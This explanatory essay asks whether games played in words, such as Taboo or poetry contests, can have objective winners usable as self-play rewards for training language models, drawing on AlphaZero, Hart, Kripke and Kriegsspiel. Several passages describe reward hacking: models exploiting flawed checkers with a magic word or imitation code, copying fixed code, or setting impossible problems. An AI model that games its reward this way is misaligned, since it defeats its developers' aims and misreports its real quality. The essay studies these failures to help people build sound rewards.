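# Objective winners in language games and in judgments of poetic beauty, as rewards for training AI

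## Why training by self-play needs a winner

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a game against copies of itself and learns from who won. This method has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any person. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The training process gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to increase the reward in later attempts. In a board game, the reward is the result. But language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do many tasks that have no winner, such as writing an essay or a condolence letter. Researchers would like to find games played in ordinary language that have a winner and teach something worth learning. How far this can go is an open question. The beauty of a poem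 is a good test because it is the standard example of something people cannot settle by rule.

### What AlphaZero had

AlphaZero, a program that Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, shows that self-play needs a winner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how AlphaZero works. A later account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), appeared in the journal *Science*.

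At its centre is a neural network that takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, and one number that estimates how the game will end. Before every move the program searches ahead from the current position, running 800 simulations, with the network's estimates steering it towards promising lines. The search yields a fresh set of move probabilities, as a rule better than the network's first guess, and the program picks its move from those. It does this for both sides. When the game is over, the rules score the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

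$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the result of the game and v is the result the network predicted, so the squared term shrinks as the predictions improve. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing large, and c sets its strength. The rules of the game determine z, and the search uses the same rules to score any finished game it reaches. Nearly everything else in the formula is the program's own estimate. Without the results of finished games, the network would only learn to match its own estimates.

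The network began with random parameters and saw no human games, but the program had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognize when a game had ended, and score it. The chess encoding represents 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero so that it plays only legal moves. DeepMind also made sure that every game had a result. Chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length counted as draws. For Go, the programmers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score a game without the players having to agree on which stones are dead.

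All this means that the reward takes almost no work to compute. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. A person who took one minute to name the winner of each game would need more than eighty years, working without sleep. The trained program then played 100 games at one minute a move against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games and lost eight. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game but barely changed the algorithm between games. The tactics of Go and chess have little in common, but both games end in an indisputable result that is easy to determine.

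### Why laboratories want the same for language

Language models get much of their ability from imitating human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this source is running low in mathematics, coding and science, and that it could never take a system far past the people who wrote the text. They add that if a human rater decides what counts as good, the system cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They want systems to learn from experience they generate themselves. Their best example outside board games is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

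Silver has a stake in this view. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that favors learning by trial and error over learning from human text. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) put its value at $5 billion. But he and Sutton acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill defined. They propose taking rewards from consequences in the world, such as exam results, heart rates, or a person's report that the cake was tasty. For a poem, the nearest equivalent is a reader's report of pleasure, which depends on taste, so the problem of an ill-defined reward returns.

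The forum post *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that chess suits self-play because its rules are evident and its success condition is clear, while language has neither. A model left to talk to itself would therefore drift, much as an isolated village develops its own dialect. The post relies on analogy, with no experiment, and doesn't address what would happen if the talk were scored, as it would be in a language game. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) is more hopeful and proposes training on many such games.

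### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers already have a reward close to the result of a chess game. This is a verifiable reward, which a fixed check computes, for example by comparing an answer to a sum with the known answer or by running a set of software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) emphasizes that a program decides the reward, rather than a person or a second neural network, which the model in training might learn to fool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, factual questions and the outcomes of games to the domains where this works.

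Researchers have concentrated on mathematics and code largely because answers there are easy to check. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and that a little preparation can make checking easier still. Once somebody has written the answer key or the test cases, a computer can check any number of attempts in seconds. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Nobody has measured the proportion, so "law" overstates the claim, but research on language models fits the pattern. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in verifiable domains, with tasks such as creative writing underexplored. Yet open-ended work such as creative writing, advice and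 explanation makes up 56.4% of real usage, according to a figure cited by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

Fixed checks have faults too. A crude matching program will reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "one half" when the answer key has 0.5. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, calls answer-matching "simple but brittle". Broken code can also pass tests that cover too little.

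### Stand-ins for a check

When no program can check an AI's output, developers train it with a substitute for that check, such as a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer in each pair. The reward model learns from many of these choices to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward.

A judge model is a language model that developers ask to rate a piece of work or to pick the better of two. It needs no special training, though some developers train it to judge.

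Researchers may make the judge's task more definite by giving it a rubric, a written list of criteria that are scored separately and then added up. A rubric for short stories might have one line for the dialogue and another for the ending, but the judge still has to decide whether the dialogue is good.

All of these invite reward hacking, which means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Motwani and colleagues trained a language model to write short fiction, with a judge model and a fixed rubric supplying the reward. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version wavered and then flattened out after a few hundred steps. (Another model, GPT-5.2, decided those wins, so the evidence rests on a disagreement between two model judges.) Reward hacking can also happen when no judge is fooled. In *Aligning Autoresearch*,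 Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write test problems for other models, and they point out that an agent rewarded only for the solvers' failures can win easily by setting impossible problems.

### Three senses of "objective"

When people call the result of a chess game objective, they mean several things at once. These meanings coincide in chess, so nobody needs to distinguish them, but in a language game a result can easily be objective in one sense and not in another.

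A winner is determinate if the rules and the record of play fix exactly one result, counting a draw as a result. A winner is judge-independent if nobody's taste or opinion decides it. A score is valid if higher scores go with more of the wanted quality. Wei's list of what makes a task trainable similarly separates "objective truth", which he explains as everyone agreeing what good solutions are, from how closely the check tracks the quality of the solution.

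Unlike the others, validity cannot be determined from the rules, because it depends on what somebody wanted the game for. In Schaul's general description, an observer outside the system has a purpose for the training, while the system learns from a proxy inside it. Learning can use the proxy to correct the system's behaviour, but it cannot correct the proxy itself.

The result of a game of noughts and crosses is clearly determinate and judge-independent. Three in a row wins, and even a child can be the referee, meaning whoever or whatever applies the rules to a case. The result is also a valid score for skill at noughts and crosses, but only up to a low level of skill, because two careful players always draw and the results then give them nothing more to learn from. It would be a poor score for intelligence.

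The party game Taboo is more interesting because people play it in words. A player draws a card with a target word, say "snow", and a few forbidden words, say "white", "cold" and "winter". The player must get teammates to say "snow" before time runs out without using any word on the card, while an opponent watches for violations. Players at a table will argue over things like whether a wave of the hand was a gesture, but most of these disputes disappear in typed text. A program can search the transcript for the target and forbidden words, and if the rules specify which word forms count, the winner is determinate and doesn't depend on a judge. The outcome does depend on what the guesser thinks of, but the guesser is making a move in the game, not judging the clue. The score's validity is less certain. If the quality wanted is clear description, a good score is decent evidence of it, but a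 married couple can win with a private joke about a skiing holiday. Two copies of one language model, playing together millions of times, might likewise settle on hints that no stranger could follow.

The instruction "Write the more beautiful poem" doesn't define a winner, because it gives no rule for choosing between two poems. Adding "and the host decides" makes the game determinate, but it also makes the host a judge, someone who says how good a thing is where no rule gives the answer. The result then depends entirely on the host's taste. It might even be valid, if the host has a good ear and if there is such a thing as a good ear, which philosophers disagree about.

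If the rule were instead "the poem with more letters wins", any program could count the letters, two correct counts would agree, and nobody's taste would affect the result. The game would be as objective as noughts and crosses in those respects, but the score would be worthless as a measure of beauty. A model trained on it by self-play would keep raising its score by writing longer texts, and it would soon stop writing poems, since a string of the letter "a" scores as well as a sonnet of the same length.

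Real judges come close to this silly example. Yu and colleagues tested models on 50 comparisons in which length was likely to mislead. GPT-4o-Mini picked the better text 24% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The newer GPT-5.1 scored 62%. With a rubric, the two models scored 66% and 78% respectively. Fifty comparisons is a small sample, but a score so far below chance suggests that GPT-4o-Mini was biased towards the wrong text.

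It is easy to write an exact rule for picking a winner, but that doesn't guarantee that the winner is the better poem. Can rules stated in words give a reward that is determinate, judge-independent and valid? Is beauty a quality that no such rule could capture, or has nobody yet found the right game for it?

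## What makes the winner of a game objective

Chess has an exact winner because of its rules. Whether a game played in words can have one too depends on what rules do in a game and how much of that they can still do when they are about language.

### What the rules of a game do

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that nobody can define games, because nothing is common to them all. Bernard Suits disagreed and defended a definition in *The Grasshopper* (3rd ed., Broadview Press, 2014). He wrote that playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition requires a goal, rules that forbid the easier ways of reaching it, and players who accept those rules because they make the game possible. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole, and the rules forbid simply carrying it there.

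In passages that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits distinguishes a game's goal from winning the game. Anyone can describe the goal without knowing the game, but winning makes sense only within it. For example, a ball could roll into a hole on a planet without golf, but nobody would have won. In Taboo, the goal might be for a teammate to say "snow", and the card forbids the obvious clues. A computer can recognize both when the teammate says the word and when a player uses a forbidden clue. In a contest to write the more beautiful poem, people disagree about when someone has reached the goal, and forbidding a few words wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

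Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountaineer would turn down a helicopter ride, as an account of Suits in the New Statesman (2019) puts it. Training by reward has no counterpart to this acceptance of the rules. The algorithm strengthens whatever raised the reward, so if the program that scores a simulated golf course doesn't check how the ball reached the hole, the trained player may well end up carrying it there. Human players often make up for a badly written rule by declining to exploit it, but a designer of games for AI can't count on that.

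The American philosopher John Searle explained how rules can make winning possible. In *Constitutive Rules*, he separates regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, from constitutive rules, which make new behaviour possible. People would eat without table manners, but without the rules of chess there would be pieces of wood on a board and no checkmate. Placani gives Searle's formula for a constitutive rule as "X counts as Y in context C". Some philosophers object that every rule is constitutive in a trivial sense, since nobody could evade a tax before there was a tax. The formula is still useful here because it separates the win (Y) from the fact that earns it (X).

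A rule can establish what counts as a win, but it can't supply the fact on which the win depends. The rule that three in a row wins at noughts and crosses works because anyone can see whether there are three in a row. A rule that the more beautiful poem wins has the same form, but it gives no way of finding out which poem is more beautiful.

Word games have a further difficulty. Reiland's *Constitutive Rules* notes that many philosophers think rules constitute languages as well as games. If they are right, a word game depends on both the few rules its designer wrote and the rules of English, which nobody has written down in full.

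### Final rulings and correct rulings

Somebody has to apply the rules of a game. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) used the example of scorers to argue against the claim that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, starts with people who play a game without an official scorer. They keep the score themselves and mostly agree, though each of them wants to win. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own opinion of the score no longer affects the result, so the score can seem to be simply whatever the scorer says it is.

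Hart accepts this only in the sense that the scorer's ruling stands. The scoring rule is unchanged and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so a ruling can be final and still be wrong. If a drunk or careless scorer in cricket records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the scorer was wrong to record it. Allowing appeals doesn't remove the problem, because whoever decides the last appeal can also err.

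Hart then imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't make a mistake. A cricketer who claims a run is applying the scoring rule unofficially, and may be right when the scorer is wrong, but a player of scorer's discretion who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. He adds that cricket could turn into scorer's discretion if wrong rulings became frequent and the players went on accepting them.

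In training, every reward is final in Hart's sense, because the algorithm uses the number it receives whether or not the number is right. Games differ in whether the number could be wrong. If a Taboo program overlooks the forbidden word "cold" in a clue, a programmer can read the transcript and prove that the program rewarded a clue that broke the rules. If a judge prefers the worse of two poems, nobody can prove the mistake unless there is a standard other than the judge's preference. A model trained on verdicts without such a standard is playing what Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and the most it can learn is to predict the scorer, which may still be worth learning if the scorer has good taste.

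Many real games involve some discretion. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), an article by a Harvard law professor, argues that even baseball umpires do more than report clear facts, because shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play also shape their calls. But this doesn't make baseball a game of scorer's discretion. Hart also thought that scorers have to choose in doubtful cases. He held only that a scoring rule has a core of settled meaning that the scorer isn't free to depart from. For example, if a pitch sails over everyone's head and the batter doesn't swing, an umpire who calls it a strike is wrong.

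### Open texture, and some doubtful clues at Taboo

Hart calls the doubtful region around a rule its open texture. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle, roller skates, and a child's electric toy car each share some features with the clear cases and lack others, so the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule covers them. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt, but they are also expressed in words that need interpreting, so someone eventually has to choose.

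Hart traced this to two limits on the people who make rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't fully decided what they want before an unforeseen case arises. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted quiet, but never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy car. A lawmaker could fix the meaning of "vehicle" by listing a few features that make anything a vehicle, whatever the consequences. Hart thought the added certainty wasn't worth settling future cases "in the dark".

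Taboo shows what freezing would involve. Take the "snow" card again, which forbids "white", "cold" and "winter", and suppose the rule is simply "don't use a forbidden word". A designer could have a program look for the forbidden words as whole words, or look for their letters anywhere in the clue. Or the designer could have a language model check whether the clue uses a word with the same meaning. The three checks treat some awkward clues like this:

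| The clue contains | Whole-word check | Letters-anywhere check | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "winters", a plural | passes | breach | breach |
| "scold" | passes | breach, since it contains "cold" | passes |
| "blanc", French for "white" | passes | passes | breach |
| "rhymes with kite", to suggest "white" | passes | passes | probably passes |
| "chilly", a near-synonym of "cold" | passes | passes | depends on how close is too close |

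Most players would say that the plural breaks the rules and that "scold" clearly doesn't. The translation is harder to judge, because it breaks no rule about English words but defeats the purpose of the card if the guesser knows French. The rhyme also defeats that purpose. "Chilly" seems like the kind of clue the game is meant to encourage. Banning everything close in meaning to the words on the card would ban good clues along with the evasions, because any useful description of snow will be close in meaning to some of those words.

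Both string checks are exact, but they disagree about "winters" and "scold". The designer can therefore get an exact winner by picking one reading of the rule and keeping to it, without having to find the one true reading. Choosing a reading this way does less harm in a game than in law. Hart points out that it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, so long as there is a clear right and wrong. Whether plurals break the rule matters about as little. Whether translations break it matters more, because a player who may use them can win without describing anything, and the score is then no longer evidence of clear description.

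A check of meaning can also make the winner determinate, because a language model can give the same clue the same ruling every time if the model and its settings never change. But nobody can write down the rule the model applies, so its mistakes are hard to foresee.

Mathematics offers some evidence on how the two kinds of check go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that compute rewards. In one of those studies, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

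String checks are not always the safe choice, because the effect of missing an equivalent answer depends on the game. In mathematics, a match earns the reward, so a player who gives a correct answer in a form the checker misses goes unrewarded. In Taboo, a match loses the round, so players can exploit the checker by using an equivalent it misses, such as "blanc". Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it.

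### Can a rule settle anything?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the book that gave language games their name, Wittgenstein (1953) describes two that have no winner. In one, a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the right stone. The other is ring-a-ring-a-roses. He uses "language-game" to mean the words together with the actions that go with them. But he also allows that a definition of games that fits only board games becomes correct once somebody expressly restricts it to board games, so he would have little reason to object when Schaul restricts "language game" to exchanges with a score.

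The doubt is that a rule can't determine what anyone should do, because any action fits the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, turned this into a famous puzzle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, "quus":

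$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she ought to have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant plus. She can't answer by reciting the rule for addition, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews replies to the sceptic. A natural reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. Kripke answered that nobody is disposed to add numbers too large to take in, so the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. He also objected that a disposition concerns what she would do, while meaning plus concerns what she should do. Other philosophers stop the argument by saying that meaning plus is a basic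 fact that can't be reduced to simpler ones, though this explains little.

In his solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for such a fact. Members of a community may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, Kripke's critics complain that he considered only the first part of the passage. In the rest, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. He writes that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that it shows, from case to case, in what people call following the rule and going against it.

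The last two replies differ over whether there are facts about meaning, but both look to what people do with a rule, so a rule in words is about as definite as the agreement among the people who apply it. A designer can measure that agreement by having several referees judge the same transcripts independently. For "don't use a forbidden word", they would probably agree on nearly every ordinary game. But their agreement covers the kinds of cases that people meet. Self-play can run to millions of games, and every unearned win makes the model more likely to repeat the trick that produced it, so play may well drift towards cases on which nobody has ever had to agree.

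A program partly escapes the puzzle because its output for each transcript is the reward, whatever rule people think it follows. The sceptic's question returns when someone claims that the output was correct, because whether a program has a bug depends on the rule its author meant. Gupta and Joshi mention a real case that resembles quus, a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the true answer is 10,000 or more. The error would not have shown up on smaller numbers.

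### Five ways of scoring

Ways of scoring a language game can be ranked by how much interpretation they require to turn the record of play into a score.

A string check takes none. The program compares characters, as when it searches a clue for "cold".

Checking a guess against a fact recorded by the game is as exact as checking a text for a string. Suppose the program shows a secret card to one of two players and records which one. A third player reads what the two write and guesses who saw the card, and the program compares the guess with its record. Unlike a plain string check, this method can use facts that no search of the text would find.

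An outcome in the world can also decide the winner. For example, two players write directions to the same house, and the one whose reader arrives first wins. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose, but traffic might decide it, and someone has to define what counts as arriving. The exam results that Silver and Sutton suggest as rewards are also outcomes of this kind. Their other suggestion, a person's report that a cake was tasty, is closer to a judge's verdict.

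A referee applies rules that a string check can't enforce, such as "no translations". The referee may be wrong, and somebody else can show that the ruling was a mistake.

A judge, unlike a referee, decides without a rule. A language model can serve as either, depending on the question. "Does this clue contain a translation of a forbidden word?" nearly always has a right answer, so a model answering it is a referee. A model asked "Which clue is more elegant?" is a judge, and the game becomes what Hart called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides.

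This order ranks scores by exactness, and a less exact score can easily be more valid. A good critic's verdict on a poem, for example, is a better measure of its quality than a count of its letters. A designer would like an exact score that still depends on a quality that is hard to judge exactly. Taboo provides one for clear description. Its program only checks whether the guesser typed "snow", but the guesser will rarely type it without having understood the clue.

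### What a referee's mistakes do to training

Suppose that a player deserves to win a share p of its games, and that the referee reverses the right verdict at random with probability e. The player's recorded wins are the deserved wins that the referee let stand, plus the deserved losses that the referee reversed:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

If p is 0.60 and e is 0.10, the player appears to win 0.58 of its games. The errors multiply its lead over an even score by 1 − 2e, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.08. The better player still wins more often, so training still pushes in the right direction, but detecting the difference with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many games. When e is one half, the verdicts are random, and above one half the worse player is recorded as winning more often.

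Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached the same conclusion for checks that pass or fail single attempts. A checker of that kind can accept a bad attempt (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative), and these errors may have different rates. Their measure of the checker's quality is J, which is 1 minus both rates, so it equals 1 − 2e when the two are the same. If b is the share of a model's attempts that are bad, then in their simplified model of training

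$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. As long as J is above zero, the share of bad attempts shrinks, and noise only slows it down. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. When they trained a model to write Python code with artificial errors in the checker, the change of direction came where the formula predicts. The formula also shows that nothing happens when b is exactly 1, because a model that never makes a good attempt gives training nothing to strengthen.

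Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although in theory a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Adjusting the learning signal for the estimated error rates can help. Cai and colleagues do this, using an appeals mechanism to find out how often the checker rejects correct answers. Nobody had tested this kind of correction on mistakes that the model can learn to cause.

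Errors that consistently favor some feature of a text are the dangerous ones. Suppose a referee picks the better text unless exactly one of the two quotes Shakespeare, in which case it picks the one with the quotation. If 20% of ordinary pairs are of this kind, and the quotation is in the better text half the time, the referee errs in only 10% of cases, the same rate as in the example with random reversals. Yet a player who always quotes Shakespeare will beat a player who never does in every game, however bad the writing.

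If ordinary texts meet at random, the 20% figure means that about 11% of them contain a Shakespeare quotation. A flawless writer who never quotes him then wins about 89% of games against ordinary opponents, losing only to those who do. A middling writer who always quotes him wins about 94%. Training will therefore favour quotation over better prose, and the habit will spread. The referee's error rate rises to 25% when half of all texts contain a quotation, then falls to zero when all of them do, because no mixed pairs remain. An audit at that stage would find no errors, even though any player who dropped the quotation would start losing.

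Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that deliberately also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but their accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was "python", the models learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. A word that the checker accepted only half the time did not cause such damage.

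A head-to-head game has one advantage over a pass-or-fail test. Once every attempt contains the magic word, every attempt passes the test, and the model has nothing left to learn from. In the Shakespeare game, the referee can still tell better from worse among texts that all contain the quotation, so the rest of the writing can keep improving. This advantage helps little if F ruins the text, as the imitation code ruined the sums.

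The survey supports the general point that whether a model can find and repeat a checker's mistake matters more than how often the mistake occurs. However, of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so applying the result to word games is an inference. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's own output, at the start and end of training, and deliberately attacking the checker. A test on ordinary games could miss the problem. Human players of Taboo probably seldom use French, so a string check that ignores translations might look almost perfect on a thousand recorded games, but two copies of a bilingual model could use French to win every round.

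## The cost of writing rules, and the proposal to train on many narrow games

A designer who catches two copies of a model winning at Taboo by speaking French can add a French dictionary to the program. The copies may then switch to German or spell the forbidden words backwards, and each trick needs its own fix. Taboo is an easy case, because the designer only has to guard a few words. Exact rules are much harder to write in an open domain, where nobody can list in advance the situations that will come up.

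### Why the rules keep growing

Suppose a designer wants two players to each write a haiku about winter, and a program to check that both qualify. The first draft of the rules requires lines of five, seven and five syllables and at least one word from a list of winter words. The designer immediately runs into unforeseen cases. "Fire" has one syllable or two, depending on the speaker. A poem about scraping a windscreen in the dark is plainly about winter but may not contain any word on the list.

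A model could also pass the check without writing a poem. "Winter winter cold" makes a line of five syllables, and one more "winter" makes a line of seven. The designer can forbid repeated words, but one of the best-known haiku by the Japanese poet Issa, about a world of dew, is mostly repetition. A programmer may not know that, so each repair also takes the time of someone who reads haiku. After all this, the program could distinguish haiku about winter from other texts, but it still couldn't identify the better of two haiku.

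### The Prussian war game

The Prussian army ran into the same difficulties in the nineteenth century, when its officers tried to write rules for battle. They trained with a war game called *Kriegsspiel*. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented an early version in 1812, and his son Georg Heinrich made the most important additions in 1824. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes how two teams sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire. When their troops met on the map, the umpire threw dice and looked up the result in a table. The tables accounted for the number and type of troops, the firing distance and the terrain, and the dice represented luck.

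Officers had to revise the rules of the Prussian war game frequently as weapons and other technology advanced. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 sets of rules that officers published between 1824 and 1903. The first had 71 pages. A version from 1862 had only 21, but one by a new author in 1877 had 112.

Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the Franco-Prussian War, set out the faults of the tables in 1873. In one of his examples, three platoons attack two in a good defensive position. The attackers lose a third of their men crossing open ground under fire. They now match the defenders in number, so the rules give them a good chance of winning. Meckel objected that real soldiers would lose heart long before a third of them had fallen. The old rules settled the whole attack with one calculation, which left out what happened along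 the way.

Meckel wanted the umpire to assess the situation after each round of fighting and then choose which column of the table to use. If the attackers were wavering, the umpire could lower their odds from "medium" to "small" or "smallest", and the dice would then decide the outcome. This was more realistic, but Schuurman thinks it probably made the game even slower, and Meckel had already complained that it was slow.

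The rules also allowed reward hacking by the players, who might one day have to fight a real battle. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* recounts that the game became more competitive, and many players exploited the rules to win instead of studying military questions.

In 1876, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian general staff officer, published a "free" Kriegsspiel without dice, tables or detailed rules. The umpire decided how each fight ended. Verdy took the idea from staff rides, exercises in which officers led imaginary troops across real countryside. The umpire on a staff ride also decided the outcome, but had to give reasons afterwards.

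The free game was simpler, and its umpire could consider anything relevant, such as morale, even if no rule mentioned it. But it needed very good umpires. Meckel had complained that even in the old game umpires were often incapable or uninterested. Such umpires did less harm in the old game because they took many of their decisions from tables. Some writers of the time therefore recommended the free game for the General Staff and the old game for officers in the regiments.

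The free game also made results harder to check. Under the old rules, anyone who knew the position and the dice throw could recalculate the result. Verdy's umpire estimated what real troops would do. His verdict could therefore be wrong, so the game was not quite what Hart called "scorer's discretion", but nobody in the room could prove a mistake. Good umpires may still have been fairly reliable. Before the First World War, the German and Russian general staffs both used free war games to test an encounter like the one that took place in East Prussia in 1914, and Schuurman reports that they drew similar conclusions.

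Historians usually say that the free game replaced the older kind from the mid-1870s. Henning disputes this because only one of the 18 rulebooks, published in 1903, drops dice completely. Another from that year lets the umpire choose whether to use them. Schuurman holds that most later German war games were free. Both could be right, since a game without detailed rules hardly needs a rulebook, and a count of rulebooks would miss it.

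Prussian officers did not need an exact winner because they played to learn and discussed their decisions after each game. Self-play has no such discussion, so the AI is trained on any error the umpire makes.

### What laboratories pay now

AI laboratories pay outside companies to write tasks for their models, together with the programs that score them. A task often comes inside an environment, such as a copy of a website where the model can click and type. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or use these environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a press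 report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Interviewees were most worried about reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the corrected code in a later version of the project. Builders have to repair a scoring program many times before it is safe from such tricks. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Even a sound scoring program can miss part of what the buyer wants. In coding, many solutions pass the tests, but some are much better designed than others.

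Tasks also stop being useful as a model improves, because it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A self-play game stays useful for longer. If the game is fair to both sides, two equally strong copies of a model have equal chances of winning however good they become, so the model keeps getting opponents of the right strength without new rules. The game stops being useful only when play becomes so good that every match is a draw, as in noughts and crosses, so a good game could be worth far more than a good task.

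When a simple program can't check a model's answers, developers can pay experts to write grading criteria. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, about 19 per physician. If the rubric for each conversation cost $200, the full set would cost $1 million.

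The survey also shows that an average over many criteria can mislead. The best models doubled their average score on HealthBench within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Poets would have fewer points of agreement on which to base a rubric than physicians, who can at least agree that someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance.

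### Cheaper ways to make a game

One way to save effort is to let people describe a goal in ordinary words and then turn the description into a scoring program. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games for a simulated bedroom for a child, with balls, blocks and furniture, and collected 98 games. In one, a player throws a ball at the wall and earns a point for catching or touching it on the rebound. The researchers translated every game by hand into a small programming language, with separate sections for what the player does and how to score it. A computer can run such a program on a record of play to calculate the score.

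Davidson and colleagues expected the translation to lose some of the meaning. The translation worked as well as it did partly because the simulator records where every ball and block ends up. They foresaw trouble with subjective goals, because listeners may understand the same words differently and no single program would match every reading. They also saw no obvious way to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school. The goal "write the more beautiful poem" is both subjective and abstract.

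They then built a system that writes new games in the same programming language. It learned to score programs by comparing the 98 real games with deliberately damaged copies, then searched for varied programs with high scores. A hundred people rated games without knowing where they came from. Generated games that shared their main features with a human game did about as well as the human games on all seven questions, including how fun and how creative they were. Generated games with less familiar combinations of features were rated harder to understand and less fun. Some combined sensible parts that made little sense together, such as throwing golf balls while stacking blocks. The raters often disagreed, so the averages are weak evidence of whether any particular game is good.

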